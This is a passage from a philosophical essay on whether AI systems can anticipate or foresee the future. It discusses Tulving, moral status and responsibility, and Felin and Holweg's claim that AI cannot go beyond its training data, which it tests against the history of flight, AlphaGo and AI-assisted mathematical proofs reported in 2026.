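Whether a system must be conscious to foresee depends on what "foresee" means. If it means representing several possible futures and using them to decide, a machine can foresee without feeling anything, just as it can lift. Masley points out that only people and animals used to lift things, yet nobody now objects to saying that a forklift lifts a crate. If foreseeing means experiencing the future in advance, it requires consciousness, as enjoying a meal does, and Tulving's argument then depends only on the claim that AI has no such experience.

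Tulving also proposed the spoon test, partly so that researchers could look for this awareness in creatures that can't describe it. This creates a difficulty for anyone who uses his view against AI, because a raven that passes the test has shown that it has experience only if passing requires experience, and in that case an AI agent that passes must have it too. One could answer that experience is a more plausible explanation of the raven's success because a raven's brain has more in common with a human brain than a computer does, but that argument depends largely on the similarity of the brains rather than on the test.

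### Evidence or definition?

In *The many aspects of anticipation*, Poli distinguishes the capacity to anticipate from the nature of the systems that have it. We can observe whether a controller starts the boiler earlier when the forecast is cold, but more observations of this kind won't tell us whether something must be alive to "really" anticipate.

Nadin's argument depends mainly on a definition. If "depends on the future" means depending on a present estimate of the future, computers qualify, and he can exclude them only by adding that the system must be alive. The argument based on Tulving also depends on what "foresight" means, although researchers can study which abilities people keep when they can't imagine their own future. Jaeger makes a testable prediction about relevance and a claim about ownership of goals that is much harder to test. Smith gives experimenters the most detailed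 guide to what to look for.

Definitions can still be useful. Zoologists were right to stop classifying whales as fish, because whales share many important features with other mammals. Similarly, if self-maintaining systems could prepare for the future in ways that other systems couldn't, a separate word for what they do would be useful. Nadin and Jaeger would need to identify such an ability and show that machines consistently lack it.

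### Moral status and responsibility

It matters little whether a heating controller anticipates a cold morning. But saying that a more capable system anticipates or plans can seem to have moral consequences, because we usually give special consideration to beings that make plans and blame them when their plans hurt someone.

According to Peter Singer and many other philosophers, a being's interests matter morally only if it is sentient, meaning it can suffer or enjoy things. On this view, even perfect foresight wouldn't give an AI system moral status if it felt nothing. Foresight isn't required for moral status either, since a newborn baby has it without being able to plan anything.

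In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues consider robust agency as a second possible basis for moral status. Robust agency is roughly the ability to set and pursue goals in light of one's own beliefs and desires. A system that had it might matter morally even if it had no experiences. If so, evidence about planning and understanding would bear directly on how we should treat AI. A chess program would probably still not qualify, since it can pursue only one kind of goal in one narrow setting.

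Ward gives a more specific account of agency, treating a system as an agent to the extent that it adapts robustly to achieve coherent goals in a range of general environments. But he considers agency only one of three necessary conditions for being a person. The others are theory of mind, which involves having beliefs about other people's beliefs, and self-awareness, which includes being able to evaluate one's own goals and change them. He knew of no tests for this last ability, and found mixed evidence on whether the language models of the time met the three conditions. He warns that if AI systems were persons, it might be wrong to try to control them.

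The main disagreement is whether anything can be bad for a system that feels nothing. Someone who bases moral status on agency could point to a dying woman who plans for her grandchildren's education. Many people think ignoring her wishes would wrong her, although she will never experience the result. Someone who requires sentience could reply that she cared about the result while she was alive, and caring involves feeling. An AI agent might have a long-term plan, as she did, without feeling anything about it.

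Moral responsibility is a separate question from moral status, since a baby has moral status but isn't responsible for anything. In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa accepts that AI systems can pursue goals without direct human control, and can set smaller goals in doing so. But she argues that these goals serve larger ones that people chose, whereas the goals of organisms, such as survival, don't come from a designer. She concludes that AI systems can't be morally responsible.

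Popa's example is an app that monitors people's mental health. If the information is ambiguous, the app overestimates the risk that a user will harm himself and advises him to seek help. We can't fully explain this by describing the software, because erring on the side of caution makes sense only given the designers' goal of encouraging people to get help. If the app fails, Popa holds the designers and programmers responsible, and possibly the medical professionals who judged it suitable for that patient.

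Getting one's goals from other people doesn't always remove responsibility. A junior doctor may be following the hospital's goals, but we can still blame her if she carelessly prescribes the wrong drug. She can understand why the goal matters, notice when an instruction would defeat it, and refuse. The app's lack of these abilities would be a better reason to excuse it than the origin of its goals. If a future system had them, Popa would need to explain why that system should still be exempt.

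Even then, the designers wouldn't automatically escape blame. Suppose the app sends an alarming message to a healthy user in the middle of the night. If the designers could have foreseen this and did nothing to prevent it, they are at fault, whether or not the app could have foreseen it too.

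## Can a system trained on past data foresee what has never happened?

The designers of a mental health app can foresee that it might alarm a healthy user in the middle of the night, even if it has never done so. They know how the app works, so they can reason about cases that haven't come up yet. Some critics say that AI can't do this because everything it has learned comes from the past. The management scholars Felin and Holweg (2024) make this argument in detail in *Theory Is All You Need*, using the invention of the aeroplane as their main example.

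### Flight before the Wright brothers

In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that people would never fly, since no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and the heaviest, such as turkeys and bustards, struggled to take off. The physicist Lord Kelvin also thought heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible. In 1896 the German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died after a gliding accident. When Samuel Langley's flying machine failed in 1903, the New York Times estimated that success would take one to ten million years, but the Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure.

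Felin and Holweg conclude that nobody who matched their beliefs to the evidence should have believed in human flight. They use the term data-belief asymmetry for believing more than the data support, or even the opposite of what the data support. They argue that new knowledge depends on this asymmetry, which psychologists usually treat as a bias, because a belief that goes beyond the data can lead people to run experiments that supply the missing data. In their view, AI can't go beyond its data in this way because its output reflects whatever is common in the text or records it learned from.

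Wilbur Wright described himself in a letter as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible", and expected to lose money and perhaps his life over it. The belief led him and his brother to ask why earlier attempts had failed. They divided the problem of flight into lift, propulsion and steering. They studied how birds position their wings in a turn rather than how much birds weigh, and built a wind tunnel to measure the lift of different wing shapes.

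Simple physics shows why LeConte's pattern was a poor guide. If a bird keeps its shape but becomes k times as long, its weight grows with k³ but its wing area only with k². Lift is proportional to wing area times speed squared, so the bird has to fly √k times as fast to stay up. A bird four times as long must fly twice as fast, and it needs about twice as much power per pound. Large muscles don't deliver more power per pound than small ones, so birds reach a size limit. An engine can deliver more power per pound than muscle, so a machine doesn't have the same limit. Someone who extrapolated only from the weights of birds would miss this.

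The Wrights' own theory was incomplete, however. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a paper about the science of AI, describes early flight as largely trial and error, with a full theory of lift coming only later. Langley, a trained scientist, also believed in flight. The Wrights' advantage over him was probably a better way of finding out what worked, rather than a stronger belief.

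### How much did the evidence rule out?

The evidence before 1903 was also more encouraging than Felin and Holweg suggest. Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides before his fatal crash, and Langley's unmanned steam-powered model flew more than half a mile in 1896. In a published debate, *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), Karim Lakhani points out that the Wrights built on 30 years of aviation research.

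Even the failures needn't have persuaded a rational person that flight was impossible. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that people can build a flying machine. If they can, she expects each attempt to fail 95% of the time anyway. If they can't, every attempt will fail. After 100 failures, Bayes' rule for updating beliefs gives:

P(possible) = (0.5 × 0.95¹⁰⁰) / (0.5 × 0.95¹⁰⁰ + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.006

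But suppose she has studied the failures and noticed that the pilots had hardly any way to steer. She would then expect, say, 99.9% of these machines to crash even if flight were possible. The same 100 failures now lower her estimate of the chance that flight is possible only from 50% to 47.5%, even though she takes all of them into account.

A person doesn't have to think success is likely to have good reason to try. Even if the chance is only 0.6%, she should try if success would be worth 1,000 times what the attempt costs. Felin and Holweg measure the strength of a belief by a person's willingness to act on it, but people also try things they don't believe will work.

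She wouldn't get the idea of looking at steering from Bayes' rule. *Theory-Based Decisions*, which develops the same approach for businesses, objects that the rule leaves out how people identify or generate the relevant evidence, and that it can't handle events nobody has thought of. This is a better objection than the claim that rational people would have given up on flight. To apply it to AI, a critic has to show that AI can't come up with the missing idea.

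### A language model in 1633

Felin and Holweg imagine a language model trained on everything people had written by 1633, the year the Catholic Church tried Galileo for arguing that the Earth moves around the Sun. Because most of those texts put the Earth at the centre, Felin and Holweg expect the model to dismiss Galileo as deluded. They think it would be more likely to endorse the astrology of the astronomer Tycho Brahe. In their view, a language model gets things right only when true claims are more common than false ones in its training data.

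Researchers at the University of Zurich have since built similar models, called Ranke-4B, trained on books and newspapers published before cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946. In his contribution to Chatterji and colleagues, Felin says that these models reproduce the dominant beliefs of their time and can't reason about new problems. He gives no scores and doesn't compare the models with people. The models are also small, so their failures would be weak evidence about what a much larger model could do with the same texts.

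Most educated people in 1633 would have failed this test too, since it holds the model to the standard of Galileo, who turned out to be right. It would be fairer to train a large model on texts from before 1900, give it the records of earlier flights that the Wrights obtained from the Smithsonian Institution, and let it request measurements from a simulated wind tunnel. Researchers could then compare its requests with what engineers proposed at the time.

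The claim about frequency is also too strong. Nanda's small network solved thousands of sums that were not in its training data, which it couldn't have done by repeating common answers. A model may well repeat the majority opinion when it answers from memory, but it can reach a different answer by working the problem out.

### Guessing at an explanation

The computer scientist Erik Larson makes a related objection in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), using the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction means working out what follows from a rule, and induction means generalising from cases. Abduction means starting from something surprising and guessing at an explanation that would make it unsurprising. For example, the Wrights' 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated from published figures. They suspected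 that the figures were wrong and used their wind tunnel to check.

Larson argues that AI systems perform deduction and induction, but that nobody knows how to program abduction (inferring an explanation) and more data won't supply it. But some recent systems propose explanations and test them. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes AutoCog, which suggests theories of human behaviour and runs experiments for which the theories predict different results. It keeps a new theory only if that theory captures people's behaviour better than its rivals. The language models inside AutoCog tend to suggest mechanisms that are common in their training data, but the testing led the system to mechanisms that they wouldn't readily have suggested. Human researchers still limit what AutoCog can explore, and it doesn't check that its code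 matches the theory it states in words.

*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) compares theories that language models and scientists developed about when people discuss race and gender inequality. The models' theories were more complicated, but they predicted the data better on two of the four tasks. The models were also quicker to drop their theories when they were given new data, which may not be a strength. The paper suggests that they may have written a new theory each time instead of correcting the old one. A system that does this might never identify what was wrong with its earlier theories.

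An agent in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on explicitly revising its beliefs. The paper proposes a protocol that records how strongly an agent believes each hypothesis. Agents using it both raised and lowered their confidence in hypotheses.

So machines can form explanatory hypotheses, and Larson's claim holds only in a weaker form. Nobody has a general account of where good hypotheses come from, in people or machines, and AI systems may need help to stick with a promising one or to revise it properly.

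### Learning from the past and going beyond it

Felipe Csaszar replies in Chatterji and colleagues that people, too, learn only from past experience. If this alone prevented foresight, nobody could have it, so the argument has to be about what a learner does with its experience. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) adds that merely pointing to differences between human and machine thinking can lead people to underestimate machines.

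People seem to learn more from less data than language models do. Felin and Holweg estimate that a child hears about 36.5 million words in its first five years, while a language model of early 2024 learned from about 13 trillion tokens, more than 350,000 times as many. This difference is a good reason to think children learn language differently, but it doesn't show that the model can't go beyond its data.

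Lakhani argues that most innovation combines existing ideas in new ways, which AI can do much faster than people. Felin answers that there are far too many combinations to try. With 1,000 components, there are over 8 trillion ways to choose five. He argues that people use theories to decide which combinations are worth trying, whereas AI relies on which things have gone together before.

Game-playing programs show that a system can narrow down its options without being limited to what people usually do. In its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo played a move that it had estimated a human player would have only a one in 10,000 chance of choosing. Its training on human games counted against the move, but its search and what it had learned by playing against itself favoured it. AlphaZero later learned Go without any human games, generating all its training data by playing against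 itself.

Felin and Holweg are therefore wrong if they mean that AI can only use the data people have collected. A narrower claim is still plausible. Self-play works because the rules of Go determine what follows from each move and who has won. Outside games, a system needs another way to find out whether an unusual idea is good.

### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics offers such a way, because a computer program can check every step of a suitably written proof. The best-known open problem in computer science, P versus NP, asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow doubts that he will live to see a proof by human or machine. In November 2026, however, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P versus NP that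 Leslie Valiant posed in 1979.

The problem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A computer can find the determinant of a table with n rows in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. VP ≠ VNP means that no method using only additions and multiplications can do this for the permanent.

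Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must be at least about 2^((log n)^(4/3)), ignoring a constant factor in the exponent. A fixed power nᵏ equals 2^(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds k log n for every k, so no fixed power of n is enough.

Felin and Holweg wrote that language models couldn't produce new knowledge except by random flukes. The training data can't have contained a proof of VP ≠ VNP, because nobody had one. The proof wasn't a fluke either, since two AI companies released theirs about four hours apart. According to Zhang's (2026) Chinese news report, *Two AI Companies Publish Proofs of "VP ≠ VNP" on the Same Day*, the Cambridge computer scientist Tom Gur said that the advance went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before. Fortnow explains that Anthropic's proof adapts a method of Volker Strassen's and combines it with other known techniques.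 Lakhani can call this recombination, but the combination was new. The proof uses almost no algebraic geometry, although a long-running research programme had tried to solve the problem that way.

Two 2026 results other than VP ≠ VNP refute the claim that AI can't contradict prevailing opinion. VP ≠ VNP doesn't, because most experts already expected it to be true. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. In October an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long it takes to solve certain logic puzzles. According to Aaronson in *Podcast about the Topic* (2026), its method solves puzzles with n variables in time that grows roughly like exp(n/√(log n)), which the hypothesis had ruled out. Much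 of the text these models learned from described both ideas as probably true.

A person who spends years on an unlikely idea, as Wilbur Wright did, may need to believe in it. A company can try such an idea without that conviction by running thousands of AI agents on it for a few days. In September, The Next Web reported that OpenAI had used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to prove a result about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. That is about 100 years of work for a single agent.

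Felin and Holweg could still say that people chose the problems, and they regard formulating a problem as a higher form of intelligence than solving one. Valiant, for example, posed VP ≠ VNP decades before any machine solved it. But solving a hard problem usually requires formulating smaller ones, as the Wrights did with lift, propulsion and steering. AI systems now seem to do this too. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain equations, depends on a new way of encoding information. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, whose talk on the proof Aaronson announced, regards this encoding as the main innovation. People still chose the large questions in these cases, but that doesn't show that AI couldn't choose them.

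### Decisions that nobody can check

Business and social decisions can rarely be checked automatically, as a formal proof can. Felin and Sako (2025), in *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, accept that AI predicts well, but argue that important decisions in new situations also require "counter-to-data" reasoning, in which people dispute what the evidence means or run experiments to produce different evidence. Investors dismissed Airbnb's founders because there was no evidence that strangers would stay in each other's homes. The founders reasoned that strangers would do so if they could be brought to trust each other, for instance with ratings, and then tested the idea.

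Some of the evidence Felin and Sako give against AI is out of date. They cite a simple puzzle: if Alice has four brothers and one sister, how many sisters does her brother have? In 2024, many language models answered one instead of two. Felin and Sako took such mistakes as evidence that more complex reasoning was far out of reach, but the proofs of 2026 show that failing easy puzzles is a poor guide to how well AI can do on hard problems.

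Their evidence from investing is more relevant. In one study, venture capital firms that used predictive software tended to back startups resembling earlier successes and were less likely to find the rare companies that did extremely well. In another, disagreement among judges was the best predictor of a startup's success. But this is also a pattern in past data, so a program could learn to look for ideas that divide experts. The first study is a good reason not to rely on forecasts from past successes, but we can't infer from it how well an agent would do if it could run its own experiments.

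Csaszar thinks AI could learn strategy if researchers made strategy easier to check, for example by having systems predict the outcomes of product launches. The forecasting tournament with Kickstarter projects was one such test. He also cites a study in which investors preferred business plans written by a language model to those that entrepreneurs had submitted to a startup programme. The investors' ratings came quickly, but they don't show which businesses would have succeeded. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman, who took part in the same debate, doubts that anyone knows what the right answers would look like for large decisions that depend on innovation.

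The Wrights' problem was closer to mathematics than to most business strategy. Their wind tunnel gave them measurements within minutes, and they could change one wing and try again. A company can merge with a rival only once, and if profits fall, managers can't rerun the year without the merger to see whether profits would have fallen anyway. The company could still test parts of its plan, such as whether customers would accept a shared brand.

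It is also hard to learn from past decisions which contrarian beliefs deserve support. Felin and Holweg admit that they chose flight as their example because the believers turned out to be right, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether an idea is deluded or ahead of its time. Suppose one in 100 unpopular business ideas succeeds, and an AI system can pick out a group in which two in 100 do. Researchers would have to follow about 2,300 of the system's choices and as many other unpopular ideas, probably for years, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard.
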